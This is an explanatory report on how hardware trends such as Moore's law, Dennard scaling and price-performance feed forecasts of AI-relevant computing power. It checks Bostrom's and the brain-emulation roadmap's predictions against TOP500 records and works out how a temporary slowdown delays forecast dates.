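# Forecasting computing power when transistor doubling slows and processors multiply

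## What doubles: transistors, processor speed and computing power per dollar

Computing power is the rate at which one or more machines carry out arithmetic. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) per second. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and many forecasts about artificial intelligence extend that growth to estimate when some level of machine ability will become affordable. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

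A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Manufacturers print billions of them on pieces of silicon called chips, and a processor is a chip, or part of one, that runs programs. For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law. If the interval stretched from two years to three for some years, a forecast that relied on it would come true late, unless buyers made up the difference by acquiring more processors. Whether they can do so depends on which quantity the forecast relies on, because people have used the name "Moore's law" for at least five quantities that no longer grow at the same rate.

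### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip. These circuits were expensive, and most went to the military. Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that they would become the cheapest way to make electronics. He reasoned that adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain point, flaws spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been growing "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore expected it to keep growing at that rate for another ten years, to 65,000 by 1975.

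The original statement therefore concerned the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component, which is smaller than the largest number anyone could print. It rested on very little data. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts four real points on Moore's graph (8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965) and a single transistor from 1959. The components also included resistors, diodes and capacitors. Transistors later came to dominate circuits, so counting them became more useful, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The forecast still did well. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, half the predicted number.

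Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips rose about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, for a combined factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called cleverness, mainly the removal of wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, and Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

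A 65,000-fold rise is sixteen doublings, one for each year. Larger chips and finer lines account for 9.3 of them, or one every 1.7 years. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls rounding the share of cleverness to half of the total, which leaves eight doublings, or one every two years. He had expected yearly doubling to continue for a few more years because of new memory chips, but these failed commercially when radiation from their own packaging was found to erase stored data, and doubling slowed straight away. Moore's law has therefore already slowed once, and the earlier rate never came back.

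### Doubling time, yearly growth and the eighteen months

The doubling time T is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that starts at N reaches N × 2^(t/T) after t years, so its yearly growth factor is 2^(1/T). In the other direction, a quantity that grows by a factor g each year has a doubling time of log 2 / log g years. The decade time is the time a quantity takes to grow tenfold, and because 10 is 2 to the power 3.32, it equals 3.32 doubling times. ("Decade" refers here to the factor of ten and not to ten years.)

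| Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | Decade time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.52 | 2.5 years | about 10,000-fold |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 5.0 years | 102-fold |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 6.6 years | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 10.0 years | 10-fold |

Writers often quote Moore's law with a doubling time of eighteen months instead of two years, a difference that amounts to a factor of three over ten years. Moore rejected the eighteen-month figure in a September 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*: "I never said 18 months". The interviewer had opened with another version, in which computer power doubles every year. In an interview with Engineer Live, Moore guessed that the eighteen-month figure came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and that it referred to computing power. In those years each new chip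 had more transistors, and the transistors also switched faster, so a processor's speed doubled sooner than its transistor count.

Measured processor speeds fit House's figure well. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that the speed of single processors on standard test programs grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, roughly a hundredfold in ten years, or a doubling every eighteen months. The figure is also about right for the number of transistors on memory chips, which according to IEEE Spectrum grew faster than the number on processors because memory is simpler to design. But a forecaster who applies it to the number of transistors on a processor will overstate how fast that number grows.

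### Five quantities under one name

Moore's law originally concerned the economics of chip manufacture. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi describes how people stretched it to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Forecasters of computing power need to distinguish five of the quantities to which the law has been applied.

| Quantity | Unit | What raises it |
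|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a count | higher density, larger chips |
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre | smaller transistors, less wasted space |
| Clock speed | cycles per second (hertz) | faster switching, shorter steps of work |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar | faster chips, lower prices |
| Total computing power | FLOP/s | more processors, faster processors |

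In this terminology "Moore's law" covers only the first row, with the count taken at minimum cost per component.

The first two rows are easy to confuse because the number of transistors on a chip is density times area, but they have grown at different rates for long periods. Moore writes that for many years the industry introduced a new process generation, or node, about every three years. Each generation doubled the density, which requires shrinking every length to 0.71 times its previous value. Industry roadmaps adopted the three-year interval as a goal, and manufacturers then moved to two years to get ahead of one another. The number of transistors on a processor had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. While density doubled only every three years, larger chips and tighter layouts must have supplied the difference, about 12% a year (an annual growth factor of 1.41 divided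 by one of 1.26).

Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum that by 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but only a few chips came close to that number. For most products, manufacturers used denser printing to make chips smaller and cheaper.

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. For about three decades, clock speed rose along with transistor density because smaller circuits can run faster. Moore noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit could run at "higher speed for the same power per unit area". *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) gave the exact rule, which is named after Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM.

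Suppose that engineers divide every length in a transistor, and the voltage as well, by a factor κ. For one process generation κ has typically been 1.4. The National Research Council sets out what follows:

1. Each transistor occupies 1/κ² of its former area, or about half, so twice as many fit in the same space.
2. Each transistor switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
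3. The energy of one switching is proportional to the capacitance (the charge that the wiring holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. The capacitance falls by κ and the squared voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, to a little over a third.
4. Power is energy per switching times switchings per second. For each transistor it changes by (1/κ³) × κ = 1/κ², which is again about half.

Doubling the number of transistors while halving the power each one uses leaves the heat per unit of area unchanged. A chip of the same size, power and cost could therefore do nearly three times the work (2 × 1.4 = 2.8) with each generation.

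Lowering the voltage was the step that failed. A transistor switches off by raising an energy barrier in front of the electrons. To keep the transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers must also lower the height of this barrier, called the threshold voltage. But heat gives electrons a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Leakage was negligible at the traditional threshold of around 800 millivolts, but it would be about ten thousand times larger at 400 millivolts. By the 90-nanometre generation, which was entering production around 2004, leakage had begun to add noticeably to the power consumption of whole chips, and designers almost stopped lowering voltages.

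With the voltage fixed, the energy used each time a transistor switches falls only by a factor of κ instead of κ³. If designers still double the number of transistors and raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4, the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. The National Research Council estimates that air can cool a chip producing at most about 130 watts, and processors were already close to that limit. Designers had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allows by dividing the work into shorter steps. A step that took 60 to 90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s took 12 to 25 by 2003–2004.

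Manufacturers can still make transistors smaller, but designers can no longer run all of them faster, which is why clock speeds levelled off around 2005 while transistor counts kept rising. Semiconductor Engineering compares an Intel Pentium 4 from 2004 with an Intel processor from about ten years later. The number of transistors rose from about 125 million to 1.4 billion and the power rating fell from 115 to 88 watts, but the top clock speed, 4.4 gigahertz, was only marginally higher. Earlier predictions had desktop processors reaching about 30 gigahertz by 2010. The additional transistors went largely into multicore chips, which contain several processors.

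### From price-performance to total computing power

Most people who train AI models care about price-performance, the amount of computation their money buys, rather than transistors or clock speeds as such. Epoch AI measures it for AI chips by adding up the peak speed of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), a doubling time of 1.7 years. It grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The pace looks similar over a longer span. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times the speed, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

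This figure depends on pricing as well as engineering. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e has about two and a half times the price-performance of the GB300, in large part because Google gets its own chips near the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Price-performance could therefore rise in a price war or fall in a shortage without any change in transistors.

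Total computing power is the sum of the speeds of all the processors available, to one project or to the world. It obeys an identity that can take two forms:

total computing power = number of processors × speed per processor

total computing power = spending × price-performance

Speed here means the average speed of the processors in question. In the second form, spending must include the money spent on everything still in use, because one year's spending gives only the computing power added that year. Both forms use peak speed and don't account for how much of it a given computation can use.

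Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too, and their doublings per year add up. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on some 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the computing power of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips per system and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Each factor alone doubles about every eighteen months, and together they double the total every nine. The largest chip count among leading systems rose from 27,648 at the start of 2019, in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, to 200,000 in March 2025, in xAI's Colossus. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that from the second to the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip became about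 1.2 times as fast.

For the second form, Epoch AI's sales data cover two full years, 2024 and 2025. Buyers spent about $120 billion on the AI chips in the data in the first year and about $196 billion in the second, 1.63 times as much. Each dollar also bought 1.91 times as much speed in the second year. The total computing power of the chips sold was therefore 3.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Measured in doublings, a little under half of that growth came from higher spending.

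## How AI forecasts have extrapolated computing power

Forecasters who date machine intelligence from hardware trends usually take three steps. They estimate how much computing power the task requires, fit an exponential curve to the speed of past machines, and read off the year in which the curve reaches the requirement. If a machine of speed C0 exists in year t0, speed doubles every T years and the task requires speed C, the forecast date is

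t0 + T × log2(C / C0)

where the logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still needed.

Errors in the computing requirement (C) and the doubling time (T) affect the forecast date differently. A forecaster who underestimates the requirement tenfold will predict a date that is too early by the time computing power takes to grow tenfold (3.32 × T), whether the target is near or far. An error in the doubling time changes the entire wait proportionally. With twenty doublings to go, a doubling time of 18 months instead of 12 moves the date from 20 years away to 30.

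### Bostrom's forecast of 1997

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used this method to make a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom wrote the paper in 1997 and added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

Bostrom based the requirement on the human brain, using two estimates of its computing power. The higher one multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. Bostrom put the product at 10^17 operations per second. This estimate assumes that a computer has to reproduce every signal at every synapse. Because the brain seems to duplicate much of its work, Bostrom thought the true figure could be much lower but not much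 higher.

The lower estimate, 10^14 operations per second, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers could already reproduce, since robot vision programs also detect edges in an image. Moravec used the amount of computation these programs need to estimate the computation per neuron, then multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, reprinted a chart of the growth in computing power from Moravec's 1998 paper on the subject, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*.

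Bostrom extrapolated from the 1997 machine with doubling times of 12 and 18 months. The results can be checked with the formula above.

| Requirement (operations per second) | Doublings needed | 12-month doubling | 18-month doubling | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
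| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | start of 2024 | |

The date of 2008 is about a year too late. The dates for the higher estimate, 2015 and 2024, look wrong by one to two years, probably because they were calculated from an unrounded figure. The four numbers in Bostrom's brain estimate multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which gives exactly those dates. These discrepancies matter little compared with the gap between the two brain estimates, which shifts the forecast dates by ten to fifteen years.

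These dates refer to the best supercomputer in the world. Bostrom allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get a machine as fast, and quoted Moravec on why the delay could be long. In the mid-1960s, AI researchers worked on supercomputers that cost $10 million. As their budgets shrank, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Budgets fell about as fast as computing became cheaper, so AI programs ran at about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for several decades. Once budgets stopped falling, speeds climbed from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 MIPS in 1997.

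Bostrom thought the trend "probably hasn't got much predictive power" beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. Computers might well keep improving at the same pace after that, but the past trend would no longer be a reason to expect it. Forecasters would have to rely on studies of what is physically feasible, which can show what engineers could build if someone wanted it but not when they will build it. By this standard, the trend supports only the earlier pair of dates, since 2015 and 2024 both fall after 2012.

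The paper also proposed a new definition of Moore's law. In the main text, Bostrom stated the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. He conceded in a note that nobody is sure what the law says, because the doubling time had varied and Moore had written about the number of components on a chip, not speed. The difference hardly mattered as long as density and speed rose together, but Bostrom expected that it might matter later. He suggested that "Moore's law" should mean exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar (called price-performance in this report). In the postscript of August 2000, he gave a more specific reason: IBM was planning a machine called Blue Gene that would get its speed from a very large number of processors rather than from dramatically faster ones. He argued that the relevant figure for dating superintelligence is how much computing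 power $100 million can buy.

The extrapolation used the fastest machine in the world, whatever its price. Ignoring price made little difference for about a decade, because leading machines kept costing roughly the same. The paper mentions a US government order for a $94 million machine capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, and the first postscript mentions an order for an $85 million machine capable of 10^13, to be installed in 2000. The leading machine of 2008 cost about $100 million and was about a hundred times as fast as the one planned for 2000.

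Bostrom's 2000 restatement of the forecast depends heavily on its starting point. He assumed a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative, and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper brain estimate of 10^17 operations per second before 2019. The fastest machine at the time performed about 10^13, and doubling that every two years gives 10^17 in about 2027. The earlier date requires starting from Blue Gene, which IBM had not yet built but expected to reach 10^15 around 2005.

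### The brain emulation roadmap of 2008

Ten years later Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg estimated the trend from data instead of assuming a doubling time. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) considers what it would take to scan a human brain in detail and run a working copy on a computer. It first collects other people's estimates of the brain's computing power. The lowest, which Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina, starts at 10^12 operations per second. The highest, which counts the switching of protein structures inside neurons, is 10^28. Even at the decade time (the time for tenfold growth) of 3.7 years that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to supercomputers, growing by the sixteen factors of ten between these estimates would take 59 years.

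An appendix fits exponential curves to several records of computer performance. It reports the results as decade times (the time taken for a tenfold increase), which are given here with the equivalent doubling times.

| Quantity | Decade time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS of single off-the-shelf computers | 7.1 years | 2.1 years |
| MIPS per 2007 dollar, same computers | 5.6 years | 1.7 years |
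| FLOP/s per dollar on the Linpack test | 7.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Speed of the 500 leading supercomputers, 1993–2008 | 3.7 years | 1.1 years |

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that supercomputers improved faster because their builders kept adding processors. For commodity machines, they used the figure of 5.6 years. They lengthened this to 6.4 years when converting from MIPS to FLOP/s, because FLOP/s had grown a little more slowly.

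The figure of 5.6 years has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years, which Sandberg and Bostrom obtained by bootstrapping, a method that fits the curve many times to random resamples of the data. The interval measures how well the data determine a single constant rate, but not whether the rate is constant, so they also fitted curves to separate 20-year windows. The results fell into groups of about 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that cheap home computers with weak processors may have pulled the average down in those years. Their final range for the future was 3.5 to 8.7 years.

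The width of that range greatly affects the forecast for a distant target. By their formula, a commodity machine costing $1 million would reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 2042. The confidence interval only shifts this date to between 2041 and 2045, but a decade time of 3.5 years would move it to 2029, and one of 8.7 years would move it to 2063.

Their main table turns the trends into dates for emulating a brain at various levels of detail. It has one column for commodity computers and one for supercomputers, both labelled as the earliest year for $1 million. The supercomputer column is wrong because it starts in 2008 with Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that performed about 10^15 FLOP/s and, by their estimate, cost about $100 million. A budget a hundred times smaller should delay every date by two decade times, or 7.4 years. The last column below corrects the dates using their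 formula for supercomputer price-performance.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, as printed | Supercomputer, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Single neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |

A note under the table makes the error worse by subtracting 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a project with $1 billion to spend. That is three decade times, for a thousandfold larger budget. By this adjustment, the project could have afforded 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, but at Roadrunner's price $1 billion would have bought only 10^16. The printed column is correct if its dates are for a $100 million machine, in which case the larger budget makes them only 3.7 years earlier.

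Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical activity within neurons is the right level of detail. The supercomputer trend still supports this conclusion after the correction, but the commodity trend doesn't reach the required computing power until almost two decades after mid-century.

### How the forecasts have done

The best long record for testing these forecasts is the TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It measures speed with Linpack, a test in which each machine solves a very large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers.

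The dates Bostrom forecast in 1997 for hardware to match the human brain have held up. He noted in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which passed his lower estimate of the brain's computing power within the forecast window of 2004 to 2008. The leading machine of June 2018 ran at 1.22 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to slides from TOP500 (2018), which passed his upper estimate within the window of 2015 to 2024. Japan's Fugaku scored 4.4 × 10^17 in November 2020 (Fulton, 2020, in *Top500*), so the unrounded upper estimate of 2.5 × 10^17 was also passed within that window.

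The current leader is China's LineShine, at 2.198 × 10^18. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it entered the list in June 2026 and kept first place in November. From the 1997 machine to LineShine, top speed doubled every 17 months on average, just inside Bostrom's range of 12 to 18. But the doubling time lengthened from about 13 months between 1997 and 2005 to 17 months between 2005 and 2018 and 23 months between 2018 and 2026.

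Bostrom's argument also depended on software, and he guessed that by about 2012 neuroscience would know enough about the brain's basic principles to supply it. In 2005, when hardware passed the lower estimate, he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A new project to simulate a piece of the cortex in detail also implied that simulating a whole brain would take some 2 × 10^19 operations per second, about two hundred times Bostrom's earlier upper estimate and still nine times LineShine's speed. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

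The roadmap's supercomputer trend has been much less accurate. Its formula implies that a $100 million machine should perform almost 10^20 FLOP/s by November 2026. LineShine, the fastest machine on the list at any price, has about a fortieth of that speed. The roadmap gave 2019 as the date for 10^18 FLOP/s, but according to the website Command Linux, the first machine to reach that speed was Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in May 2022. Frontier also missed the September 2020 date that The Next Platform, a news site, had projected from its own Moore's-law line through the leading machines.

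The largest error is in the forecast for the slowest machine on the list. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a research project could count on a machine about as fast as number 500, which would cost around $10 million. They expected its speed to grow tenfold every 3.92 years from 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008. (They print the unit as FLOPS, but the number makes sense only in millions of FLOPS.) That implies 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in June 2018, when the actual figure was 7.2 × 10^14, and 4.5 × 10^17 in November 2026. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, gives 2.86 × 10^15 for November 2026, about 1/160 of the forecast. Since 2018 the speed of the slowest machine on the list has doubled only about every four years.

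Most of the gap opened after 2013. Fulton describes an analysis by Erich Strohmaier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who added up the speeds of all 500 machines. Until June 2013, the total grew a thousandfold in about 11 years, doubling every 13 months. At the rate since then, the same growth would take about 20 years, with a doubling every two years. The slower rate has continued, with the total rising from 1.21 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2018 to 1.957 × 10^19 in November 2026, a doubling every 2.1 years.

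Strohmaier blamed an economic downturn that led research institutions to postpone replacing their machines by at least two years. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, considered a slowdown in chips the most obvious explanation. Supercomputers had historically outpaced Moore's law because buyers bought both better chips and more of them. When chips improved more slowly, Feldman writes, buyers did order bigger systems, but the cost of electricity and the power supply of their buildings limited the size of those systems. They also kept old machines longer, so that by 2017 the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008. In November 2026 only 27 of the 500 systems were new, a record low. This is a discouraging precedent for the idea that more processors will make up for slower chips, since these buyers were free to add processors and total growth still slowed.

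The TOP500 list, however, is an incomplete record of the world's large computers. Its organisers, as 翁 reports, have noted that more and more new hardware goes into large AI clusters instead. Pilz and colleagues found 2.5-fold yearly growth for leading AI supercomputers, well above the 1.86-fold that the roadmap's supercomputer trend requires. Measured speed also depends on numerical precision. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) include results from a test that allows lower-precision numbers for much of the work. On that test El Capitan, in second place on the main list, reaches 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly ten times its Linpack speed. Brain estimates do not specify a precision, so a forecaster could compare them with either figure, and at an 18-month doubling time that choice shifts the forecast by about five years.

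Graphics processors (GPUs) can be used to test both the starting level and the growth rate in the roadmap's formula for commodity hardware. The formula starts from 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate about whether consumer GPUs already cost only about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s. That would be 5 billion FLOP/s per dollar, which the formula doesn't reach until 2028. Few programs achieve a GPU's advertised peak speed, but even if that speed were divided by ten, the formula's starting level would be more than two hundred times too low. The formula's growth rate was much closer to the actual one. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much speed per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years, compared with every 6.4 years in the formula.

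### How far a trend can be trusted

A few successes and failures are weak evidence of whether extrapolation works in general, so researchers have tested it on many technologies at once by hindcasting. They make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws this way in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using cost and production data on 62 technologies. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but in a later paper one member of the group and a new co-author describe these two laws as forecasting about equally well.

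Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law are hard to tell apart when cumulative production grows exponentially. A power of cumulative production then also changes exponentially with time, so both laws predict the same costs. Their predictions differ when production growth changes. If demand falls, progress slows under Wright's law, while costs keep falling on schedule under the generalised Moore's law.

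The later paper also estimates how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n(t) with standard deviation K. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats every departure from it as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so after a bad year costs continue to fall from the higher level and do not return to the old line. A random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest observation and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead.

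Suppose that the forecaster estimates the drift and the noise from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast, measured in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date, and would remain even if the drift were known exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year and so grows faster. The first factor corrects for having to estimate K, and is close to one unless m is small. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the data reach back, the main risk is that the estimated trend is wrong.

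Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24 from 38 years of data on transistor prices. That drift halves the price about every 17 months. Over ten years, the forecast price falls by a factor of about 150, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction, equivalent to 1.8 years of decline at the usual rate. The typical error would be 3.7 years if the forecast were based on only five yearly changes.

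Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress makes the next more likely to be fast too. They extended the model by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. They estimated θ at 0.19 for transistor prices, which raises the typical ten-year error from 1.8 to about 2.0 years.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond used the price histories of 53 technologies to make every forecast possible from five previous yearly changes. Of the 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 were for horizons of up to twenty years. When they rescaled the errors by the size that the extended model predicts, the errors followed approximately the same distribution across very different technologies and horizons. The histories include several clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to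 make forecasting useless.

This is good evidence that extrapolation errors have a predictable size, but the sample includes only technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full period. A forecaster in the middle of that period could not have known which ones to drop. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the risk that improvement stops.

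The formula also gives rough error bars for the roadmap's supercomputer forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom had fifteen years of TOP500 data and were forecasting more than eighteen years ahead, to November 2026. If the speed of number 500 varied about as much from year to year as the hardware prices in Farmer and Lafond's data, where K lies between 0.24 and 0.38, the typical error without persistent shocks would be a factor of 5 to 14. The actual error was a factor of 160, or two to three typical errors on a logarithmic scale. Chance could barely account for an error that large, so a lasting change in the trend around 2013 is a better explanation.

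### Whether firms make the trend come true

A critic can accept all these statistics and still object that past exponential growth does not cause future growth, and that a forecaster who doesn't know why computers improved can't know when they will stop improving. Bostrom conceded in 2000 that Moore's law is not really a law, "but merely an observed regularity" that could end at any time. His main reply was inductive: computing power had kept growing through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, so its growth did not depend on any one technology.

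He also argued that the trend sustains itself because chip manufacturers use Moore's law to decide what to develop next. A company that falls behind the expected pace will bring an uncompetitive product to market, so each firm that believes in the trend has a reason to spend whatever it takes to keep up, and their combined efforts keep the trend going. Moore's account of manufacturers racing to shorten the interval between process generations supports this. Sandberg and Bostrom add that companies with a large stake in continued growth will pay to close technological gaps as they appear.

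The reply explains well why transistor counts rose so steadily, but it supports the forecasts less than it may seem to. Firms can only meet targets that are physically possible, and the same manufacturers could not keep raising clock speeds after 2005 even though they had every reason to. A plan to put more transistors on a chip also doesn't guarantee better price-performance, the trend Bostrom wanted to extrapolate.

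Money is another limit. Bostrom noted in 1997 that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, and that such spending must eventually level off. Sandberg and Bostrom thought growth was more likely to end because of weaker demand, lower expectations or rising factory costs than because of an insurmountable technical obstacle. They described a loop in which people expect faster hardware, write more wasteful software, and then need faster hardware to run it. If hardware improved more slowly, programmers would have a reason to write efficient software, customers would have less reason to upgrade, and chip makers would earn less from each new generation.

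Planning around Moore's law can prolong a slowdown as well as growth. Fulton writes that supercomputer operators used to rely on it to decide when replacing a machine would be worth the money. Operators who expect slower progress have reason to wait longer, and manufacturers who expect them to wait have reason to spread their investment over a longer period.

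## What a temporary three-year doubling time does to a forecast

When doubling slows down, every forecast based on the old doubling time comes true late. The delay depends mostly on what happens after the slow years. In a temporary slowdown, the doubling time lengthens from T0 to T1 for D years and then returns to T0. Three other patterns are hard to distinguish from this one while growth is slow, but they affect forecasts differently. The table compares their lags, where a lag is how many years after the original trend the slowed trend reaches a given level.

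| Pattern | Growth after the slow years | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary slowdown | returns to the old rate | builds up for D years, then stays constant |
| Permanent slowdown | stays at the slower rate | keeps growing |
| Pause | returns to the old rate after D years of no growth | D years |
| Slowdown with catch-up | exceeds the old rate until it reaches the original trend | shrinks to zero |

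The slowdown of Moore's law in the 1970s was permanent. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted two growth rates to the number of transistors on leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013, and found that the doubling time rose from 14 months to 25 months. Bostrom thought in 1997 that the doubling time had already returned to about one year, which would have made the slowdown temporary.

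### Shortfall and lag

In D years, the original trend would have produced D/T0 doublings, while the slowed trend produces only D/T1. The difference is the number of missing doublings, and raising 2 to that power gives the factor by which computing power falls short:

shortfall factor = 2^(D/T0 − D/T1)

Once the old rate returns, each missing doubling takes T0 years to supply. The lag is therefore the number of missing doublings times T0, which simplifies to

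lag = D × (1 − T0/T1)

Suppose the doubling time lengthens from two years to three for ten years. Computing power then doubles 3.33 times instead of 5, so it ends up lower by a factor of 2^1.67, or 3.2. This puts it 3.3 years behind the original trend, a third of the ten years. If the original doubling time is eighteen months, the same slowdown to three years removes twice as many doublings, which leaves computing power lower by a factor of 10 and five years behind.

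| Old doubling time | Five years at three-year doubling | Ten years at three-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 10, lag of 3.3 years | factor of 102, lag of 6.7 years |
| 18 months | factor of 3.2, lag of 2.5 years | factor of 10, lag of 5 years |
| 2 years | factor of 1.8, lag of 1.7 years | factor of 3.2, lag of 3.3 years |

If additional processors were as useful as faster ones, buyers would have to multiply their number of processors by the shortfall factor to stay on the original trend.

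The lag formula applies to targets that computing power reaches after the slow years. A target reached during those years, n doublings above the starting level, takes n × T1 years instead of n × T0, a delay of n × (T1 − T0) years. Ten years of three-year doubling raise computing power about tenfold. If the old doubling time was two years, a target four times the starting level is delayed by two years, and every target more than about ten times the starting level is delayed by 3.3 years.

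If the slowdown is permanent, the delay is n × (T1 − T0) for every target. Ten doublings take 30 years instead of 20, and twenty take 60 years instead of 40. A permanent slowdown therefore changes long-range forecasts most, while a temporary one has its largest effect, relative to the length of the wait, on forecasts of the next decade or two.

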